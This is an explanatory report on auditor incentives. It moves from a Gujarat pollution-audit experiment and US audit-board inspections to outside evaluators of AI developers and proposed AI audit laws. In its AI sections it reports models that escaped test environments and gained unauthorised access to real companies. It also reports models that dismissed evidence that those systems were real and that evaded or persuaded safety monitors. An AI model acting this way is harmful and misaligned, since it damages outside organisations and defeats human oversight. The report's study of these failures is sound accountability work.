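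In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts all pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the errors for water and air separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

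Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants still under the old rules. The researchers did not warn those plants' auditors or base their pay on the results.

### What the auditors reported and what the plants emitted

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks put only 19% in that range and found 59% above the limit. The auditors also overlooked some very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a measurement.

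The pattern was similar across the eight air and water pollutants in the analysis.

| Rules | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The gap is the study's measure of false reports of compliance. The new rules cut it by 23 points, or about 80%.

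In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the difference did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones. A stricter comparison, which also allowed for the true pollution at each plant, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

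About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the small difference in air pollution could have been chance. Part of the result also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The researchers think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

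The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three points, which could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions because the regulator mainly punished extreme pollution. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

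Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions, especially about how much harm the pollution does.

### What the experiment leaves open

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which part worked, though there are some hints. Reported pollution at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, although something else might have changed at the start of that year. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, apparently because they realised they could be back-checked there too.

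The parts probably depend on each other. A plant that can still choose its auditor can look for a lenient one, even with back-checks. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can still bribe an auditor who is paid from a central fund. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part might get little benefit.

The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year under both sets of rules, and more accurate auditing cannot reveal what happens at a plant that avoids being audited.

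The method also may not work for other kinds of audit. Two teams can measure the same smokestack with the same equipment, but how much a bank will lose on its loans and whether an AI developer's safety precautions are adequate are matters of judgment, and two honest auditors may disagree. A second auditor could still check whether the first examined the evidence it claimed to. Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

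### How the American audit board inspects auditors

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation under the authority of the SEC, which appoints its members. Congress let companies go on choosing and paying their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen had supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this.

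The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year, and other firms at least once every three years. Inspectors pick some audits because they look risky and others at random, then review the files. Their most serious criticism, a "Part I.A" deficiency, means that the auditor signed off on a company's accounts or financial controls without enough evidence, though the accounts may still be correct. The board notes in its *Inspection Procedures* that an inspection is not designed to find every deficiency, even in the audits it covers.

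The law requires the board to publish a report on each inspection, but the board decides most of what goes into it. *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, says that the early board chose to publish only some kinds of deficiency and to withhold the names of the companies audited. The board later published more kinds. Without the names, an investor who reads that an audit was inadequate cannot tell whether it was the audit of a company they have invested in.

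In the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*, Congress barred the board from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Quality control here means the firm's systems for doing audits properly across all its clients. The board explained in 2004 that publishing the criticisms before a firm could respond might give a misleading impression. The threat of publication also gives the firm a reason to fix the problem.

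Investors may therefore rely on a firm for a year or more without knowing about a weakness that affects many of its audits. If the firm fixes the weakness, they may never find out about it. According to the PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, the board does not comment on how it decides whether a particular firm has done enough, so investors also have to trust its judgment.

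Bad findings seem to hurt audit firms. *Monitor Reputation and Transparency* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2018) cites studies in which firms with deficiencies lost market share, raised their fees more slowly and were more likely to lose clients. The evidence on fees comes from a study of a single disciplinary order, against Deloitte in 2007. Lost business gives a firm a reason to do better audits but also to fight the findings, and it does not show that audits improved.

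### When exposing a bad auditor might backfire

Marinovic and Szydlowski use an economic model to ask whether a regulator should reveal what it knows about an auditor's quality. The regulator in their model cares only about the public interest. Auditors are either good, catching every attempt by a company's manager to manipulate the accounts, or "strategic", catching manipulation only if they make an effort they would rather avoid. Outsiders do not know which type an auditor is.

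Let x be the probability that outsiders give to the auditor being good, which is its reputation. Let a be the chance that a strategic auditor catches manipulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the manager then manipulates the accounts by

m = (1 − x) × (1 − a)

This is the manager's chance of getting away with it. If x is 0.5 and a is 0.4, m is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

If the auditor misses manipulation, a scandal may follow, and more manipulation makes a scandal more likely. A scandal proves that the auditor is not good, which permanently destroys its reputation and the fees that depended on it. A strategic auditor therefore gains more from effort when managers manipulate more and when its reputation is worth more.

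If effort is moderately expensive, a strategic auditor makes any only when its reputation is middling and outsiders are unsure about it. An auditor with a poor reputation has little to lose, while one with an excellent reputation has a lot to lose but faces little risk, because managers expect it to catch them and hardly manipulate the accounts.

Revealing the auditor's type removes this uncertainty. In the example above, m is 0.3 if the regulator stays silent. If the regulator reveals the type, there is a 50% chance that the auditor is good and m falls to 0, and a 50% chance that it is strategic. A strategic auditor then has no reputation left to protect and stops trying, so m rises to 1. Average manipulation therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Promising to reveal the type on a fixed future date also does harm before that date, because a strategic auditor knows it will lose its reputation anyway.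 Marinovic and Szydlowski show that such a promise is worse than never revealing anything.

The regulator can do better than staying silent by revealing information at unpredictable times. For an auditor with a poor reputation, it should release bad news. As long as none appears, the auditor's reputation improves and soon becomes worth protecting. For an auditor with a fairly high reputation, the regulator should release good news, because its absence keeps outsiders unsure. It should say nothing about auditors with the best reputations. In practice, a regulator could approximate this by choosing what evidence to look for, since it cannot predict when an investigation will succeed.

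In the model, a regulator that always published praise and hid criticism would do worse than one that revealed nothing. Nor is the model simply an argument for weak regulators, because when penalties for manipulation are harsher, managers manipulate less and auditors relax, so the regulator should reveal bad news about more of them.

These results are weak evidence against the PCAOB's 12-month rule, which sets a fixed delay. The rule is meant to give a firm time to improve, but an auditor in the model can never change its type. The model also has only one auditor, so clients cannot respond to bad news by hiring a better one.

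A more basic assumption is that clients pay more for an auditor who is more likely to catch manipulation. Many plants in Gujarat evidently did not want an accurate auditor. If an auditor's clients prefer leniency, it has little reason to protect a reputation for accuracy, so disclosure does less damage to its incentives. In the model, disclosure leaves average manipulation unchanged when an auditor would make no effort regardless of its reputation. The argument for silence is therefore strongest for auditors whose clients value accuracy. The argument is also easy to misuse, because a real regulator protecting its own reputation could cite the auditor's incentives as its reason for hiding a miss.

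### The audit board in 2026

The SEC has removed four of the PCAOB's five board members and cut the board's budget and members' pay, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026 after 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest audit firms (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

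That month the board published unusually good results for the four largest firms. Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 26% of the audits they reviewed in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025.

George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that audits improved that much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. He puts the odds of such a large drop by chance at 1 in 14,000. Another possible explanation is that the inspectors chose easier audits or judged them more leniently.

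Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report with the board, and another 30 days to ask the SEC to review the final version. In 2025 the reports on all four firms had the same date. In 2026 two were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and Ernst & Young's 22 July, which might mean that PwC and Ernst & Young had contested theirs. One law firm had told audit firms there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. The board's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for Ernst & Young, and neither agency has said whether the three stayed out of decisions about the firm.

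This would be capture if it happened, but Kramer admits he is speculating, and nobody has produced a deleted finding. Some of the improvement also began before Logothetis arrived. In September 2025, the acting chair said early results from that year's inspections already showed fewer Part I.A deficiencies (Bloomberg Law, *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator*, 2025). Kramer complained in September 2026 that the board had not explained the new results. In October its staff reported that audit quality had continued to improve across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, 2026). That report cannot settle the matter, because it comes from the organisation whose leniency is in question.

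Logothetis also wants inspections to make more use of audit firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, which might lead the board to inspect more individual audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This approach would build on a new standard that requires each firm to evaluate its quality control every year and report to the board. In June the board was considering changes to that standard because firms had found parts of it too expensive, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*.

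In August 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published ideas that its staff had discussed with a council of outside advisers. The board has not approved these ideas. The staff suggest grading each finding by severity, publishing some significant findings that reports now leave out, and dropping some minor breaches from reports. Inspectors might review only 10 to 25 audits at a large firm that seems low-risk, plus some they choose for particular risks. In 2025 they reviewed 64 at each of the four largest firms.

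A smaller sample would make the published rates less informative. If 10% of a firm's audits were deficient, a random sample of 15 would include no deficient audits about one time in five. With a sample of 64, that would happen about one time in 850.

Focusing inspections on quality control could also make more of the board's criticism private, because Congress restricted publication on that subject. The staff's plan would still keep new criticisms of quality control confidential for at least 12 months. The focus may be sensible anyway, since one bad system can spoil hundreds of audits.

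Companies could look into the 2025 results without waiting for the PCAOB or Congress. The law stops the PCAOB from releasing draft findings, but an audit firm may show them to a client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. Kramer suggests that these committees ask their auditors whether any findings disappeared between the draft and the final report, and why.

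## What AI evaluators and testers disclosed about their own limits in 2026

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, do most of the checking themselves. Their safety teams test a model before release, monitor it in use and write reports on its risks. Outside evaluators repeat part of this work. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do and reviews developers' risk reports. Governments also test models, through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

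When a model does harm, the company that built it has failed, and so has anyone who tested it beforehand and saw no sign of trouble. The tester's failure is the miss, and both failures can happen inside one company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Leaving them off was an operating error, and Anthropic's own checks missed it for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August 2026.

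### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic argued that its models probably cannot do much harm unnoticed, and that the misalignment it already knows about should do little damage. It thought it very unlikely that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment it did not know about, and expected its safeguards to prevent much of the harm if it was wrong. The report also lists ways this argument could fail, for instance if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

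METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or delete any part of it, but deleted nothing. After Anthropic commented on the draft, METR made small changes to the wording and methods and kept all its conclusions.

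The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability protects people only until models improve, so this conclusion applies to the models of 15 July and gives little reassurance about later ones.

They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a high risk if there had been one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the methods rate the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially thought low and high risk equally likely should be only about 61% confident that the risk is low after seeing a "low" rating. If the methods gave that rating only 5% of the time when the risk was high, the reader could be 95% confident.

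*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, summarises METR's reasons. Anthropic had used a benchmark to estimate whether its models could evade its internal monitoring. METR thought the benchmark left out important tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and noted that models had since done this in real incidents. Some incidents also looked like misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances, which the report had called unlikely.

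The internal report also contained examples of worrying behaviour and the monitoring system's response to each. After reading them, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker, and models more likely to sabotage safety research, than the public evidence suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld and have people attack the whole monitoring system to find its gaps.

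METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, when it examined a February report in which Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that the staff survey Anthropic cited was poor evidence for this, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic was expected to amend the report, so METR published one review of the original and another of the amended version, and told readers to rely on the first. METR could have spared Anthropic embarrassment by publishing only the second.

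Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before METR's October review, gives the company's general answer to complaints about withheld evidence. It says that some safety information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore proposes to show evaluators far more than it shows the public and to let them publish their conclusions with reasons.

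### Why METR could criticise Anthropic

METR's harshest statement in October was about Anthropic's methods. Criticising a developer probably helps an evaluator's reputation on balance, at least among readers who want strict evaluators. Admitting its own weaknesses is riskier for its reputation, but METR has done some of that too. It has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

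Money is part of the explanation. Anthropic has been discussing a trial in which METR and other nonprofit evaluators would pay for their own work inside the company. Accenture, a consulting firm, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic would prefer a pooled or government fund to pay evaluators, but neither exists, so it pays Accenture directly, much as plants in Gujarat paid their pollution auditors.

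METR can still see only what Anthropic permits. Under the arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk team. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, and they usually cannot see the internal design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require METR to remove certain defined kinds of information, and it has the final say on what falls into those categories. METR may say publicly how much access it had. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access see much less and need the company's approval to publish.

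Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its social ties would probably disqualify it under the rules for accountants, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. The last objection is the strongest, since Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a company cannot send the NTSB away from a crash site. METR has also said in the past that it did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. It does have some protection, because journalists would notice if Anthropic expelled an evaluator it had publicly invited in. A little-known evaluator that depended on one developer for both money and access would have much more reason to soften its findings.

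From February 2026, METR also ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, might slip out of control inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. According to a machine-made summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR explicitly left out the risk that AI might undermine human control indirectly. METR also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

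METR later had greater access at Anthropic, which produced more evidence that it could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, which sounds broader than the defined kinds it had announced three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions, report that Anthropic had made cuts, and describe which important evidence it could not discuss, but readers cannot judge that evidence for themselves.

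In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review also exposed a difference between the public and private reports, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

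Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, whereas accountants can check a company's books against settled rules. Experts who see the same evidence may therefore disagree, and outsiders who see only a verdict cannot tell how much of it is judgment. METR itself said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers cannot check METR's verdict, though it is still more useful than Anthropic's alone.

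METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in May, October and November. None of those reviews shows what would happen if METR concluded that the risk was high and Anthropic disagreed.

### Test runs that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident surprised officials, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). McKerchar says in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs.

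Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had been running security exercises built by an outside partner. It told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products, which is usual in such tests.

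The July search missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't find it until August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and disclosed it in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

METR published a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 in March, two months after the fourth incident. Anthropic did not yet know about the incident, so it could not have told METR. An evaluator that relies on a company's files will miss whatever the company has missed, unless it can search the records itself.

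Other developers reported similar cases. In August 2026, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed one ("An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing"). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's models had entered the systems of three companies ("Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI").

Anthropic's detailed September account includes the company's analysis of the models' reasoning. Anthropic also released the full transcript of the run it considered most worrying and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from other periods and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

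### What Anthropic's own checks missed

Anthropic's account describes several misses by its own checks, as well as the models' misconduct.

| Check | What it missed | How the miss came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | How recklessly some models would act against real systems | A search of old transcripts in July |
| The July search | The incident from January | Preparation of files for METR in August |
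| The July explanation | Signs that models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real | A longer analysis, published in September |
| A new monitor that reads models' reasoning | The incident involving Claude Mythos 5, in a later trial | Anthropic's own test of the monitor |

Before release, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no solution within its limits and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. When the company later built a simulated one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. At that rate, two runs would have had a 96% chance of revealing the behaviour, so the testers seem to have missed it because they had not tried the situation, not because the behaviour was rare.

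This miss was harder to avoid than it looks in hindsight. Anthropic built the simulation around a situation it already knew had caused trouble, whereas a tester before release has to choose from a huge number of possible situations. The company also cautions that models may behave differently in the real world.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is only mildly reassuring, because a search with a 50% chance of catching each such incident would still find all four one time in 16. Claude was also judging other Claude models, which might be a problem, as the monitor's failure in the table shows. That monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being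 harmed.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and said the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. TechSpot quoted the phrase "failure of operational security". By September the company thought the models had tended to ignore or misread evidence that the systems were real. It regretted making strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's statements, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

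Anthropic had taken a similar position in a letter to Congress. The critic Nathan Calvin, whose complaints appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), objected to the letter's statement that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

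Either haste or a wish to protect its reputation would explain why Anthropic's first account was too mild. The mistake favoured the company, because faulty settings are easier to fix than a reckless model. However, the later conclusion depended on experiments that take time, such as rerunning the models from various points in a transcript. Anthropic also corrected itself within about six weeks, before METR had reported. But it knew that METR would read the transcripts, so a mild account was unlikely to last.

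A request for records can make an organisation examine them more closely. Anthropic found the January incident only because it was preparing files for METR's review, before METR had read any transcripts. The OTS likewise reported more backdated payments after its inspector general asked about them.

### When governments find out

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's November report "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach". The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

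The breach was OpenAI's failure, and Australian officials could hardly have judged OpenAI's handling of an incident they did not know about. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it chose not to tell the government for about three months, but if it discovered the breach only in September, its monitoring was at fault. The dates of the breach and the notice are not enough to tell which happened. In OpenAI's favour, Fortune reported that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October.

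Security concerns could justify a short public silence, since others could exploit a weakness announced before it is repaired. But the system's owner has to know about the weakness to repair it. The OTS had little reason to keep IndyMac's false entry from the FDIC, though telling the FDIC might have made the bank fail sooner. OpenAI had even less reason to keep the breach from the Australian government.

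On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's security testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without its usual safeguards. The model's conduct reflects on Anthropic, but the institute had set up the test, so reporting the incident also drew attention to the institute's own decisions.

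The institute also described the limits of its methods in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", published in December 2026. Testers read models' reasoning for signs of bad intent, but the institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Recent models were also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape weak simulated environments, the recent ones more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading visible reasoning.

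This warning is useful, but easier to make than an admission about a particular test. The limits apply to every tester, so the institute loses little standing by describing them. It would show more candour by naming a model it had tested and wrongly judged safe, or by publishing a count of such errors.

### How much secrecy security requires

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In early November The Information reported that officials would not release information about the framework ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework"). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

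There are good reasons to keep parts of such a programme secret. A list of the attacks a model can carry out would help criminals. Published test questions would soon lose their value, because a developer could train its model to answer them, and the model might then pass without being safe. Companies would share less if officials could pass their trade secrets on to rivals.

These reasons apply much less to the rules of the programme. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing which agency runs a test, how long it takes, what happens after a bad result, or whether testers must report a danger they overlooked. TSA had a better case for keeping its testers' methods secret. While the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot check whether CAISI or any other agency involved has that reporting duty.

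Anthropic's redactions are easier to assess because METR saw what the company had withheld. A competitor could probably use details of how Anthropic speeds up its research, and if rivals built dangerous models sooner as a result, the harm would be more than commercial. But a sentence admitting that the speed-up might exceed a factor of two would help a competitor very little. In October METR had also read four withheld items and thought the public should see them. METR may have misjudged a danger that Anthropic understood better, but its advice is still better evidence than a developer's own assurance, because METR had nothing to lose if the items embarrassed Anthropic.

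## The audit schemes being set up for AI companies

METR can examine Anthropic only while Anthropic allows it. In 2026 the White House, members of Congress and several states began to set up schemes that would make outside audits routine in frontier AI development. Some of these schemes rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to audit AI developers. In nearly every scheme, the company would still choose and pay its auditor.

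Whether an auditor reports the problems it missed probably depends on who hires it, what it can see and who finds out if it was wrong. The table compares the main American schemes on these points.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor may see | What the public sees | Who investigates an auditor's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | The company | The company | Whatever the company agrees to | No report required | Nobody in particular |
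| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit (bill in Congress) | The company | The company, but the fee cannot depend on the result | Everything it reasonably needs, under the company's security rules | A summary and a redacted report | Nobody in particular |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill in Congress) | The company, from a list of licensed IVOs | The company | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as it reasonably needs them | A summary and a redacted report | The Commerce Department official who licensed the IVO |
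| Illinois law (audits from 2028) | The company | The company | The law sets access rules | The law sets publication rules | Nobody named in the official summary |
| California laws (IVO rules by 2028, registry by 2029) | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company, but an IVO's fee cannot depend on the result | Whatever the company agrees to | Information about the auditor, not the results of each audit | A state agency, if the auditor broke the rules of conduct |

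### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord is two pages long and creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, and an internal team should confirm that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

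In early December, the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

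The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they must have any standards to audit. An auditor hired this early may help write the standards and then have to judge its own work.

It is also unclear what the auditors will do. Under the accord, they are to assess whether a company's controls work, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says they will "monitor model safety". An auditor could assess controls mostly by reviewing documents and interviewing staff, whereas monitoring safety would require watching the models.

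Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and outside reviews of auditors' work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also asks for rules. He argues that rules protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them with worse work.

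Both have a commercial interest in strict entry rules, which would keep cheaper rivals away from their firms. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. But the danger they describe is real, as some plants in Gujarat could buy a pollution report for a quarter of the price of an honest audit.

Qualified auditors would still lack reliable tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure. Two accredited auditors using the same poor test would miss the same danger without knowing it.

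### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would give auditors more power than any other scheme in the table. In September it was still before two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill grew out of a discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under that draft, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would have licensed the IVOs, and developers would have faced fines of $1 million per violation. Industry objected to the "aggressive auditing regime", as the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill keeps the IVOs and the fines but moves licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

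The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years would hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass this audit by following it. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need an IVO to judge whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough.

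The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get a finished report changed before the government saw it. The IVO would also have to describe any limits on its access, which METR's experience at Anthropic suggests readers need to know.

The public would see less. Within 30 days, the developer would post a summary and a copy of the report, redacted to protect trade secrets, security and a few other interests. If the attorney general or a participating state's attorney general thought the redactions were excessive, the Under Secretary would review them. But nobody could obtain the full report through freedom of information law, whereas anyone can request a material loss review after a bank failure.

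### An auditor that finds its own mistake

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days if new information, new model abilities or changes to a model convince it that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The developer has to publish the IVO's regular reports but does not have to publish these notices. The public might therefore not learn that an IVO had withdrawn a finding until the next regular report, up to six months later.

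The bill's licensing rules could discourage IVOs from making such corrections. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards. To keep its licence, the IVO must show that it had identified the weakness, that it had recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to carry out that remedy and not from any fault in the IVO's own work.

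This exception protects an IVO that warns a developer in time, but not one that admits to a poor assessment. On a literal reading, an IVO could lose its licence after promptly reporting its mistake and persuading the developer to fix the problem, because the developer would not have refused anything.

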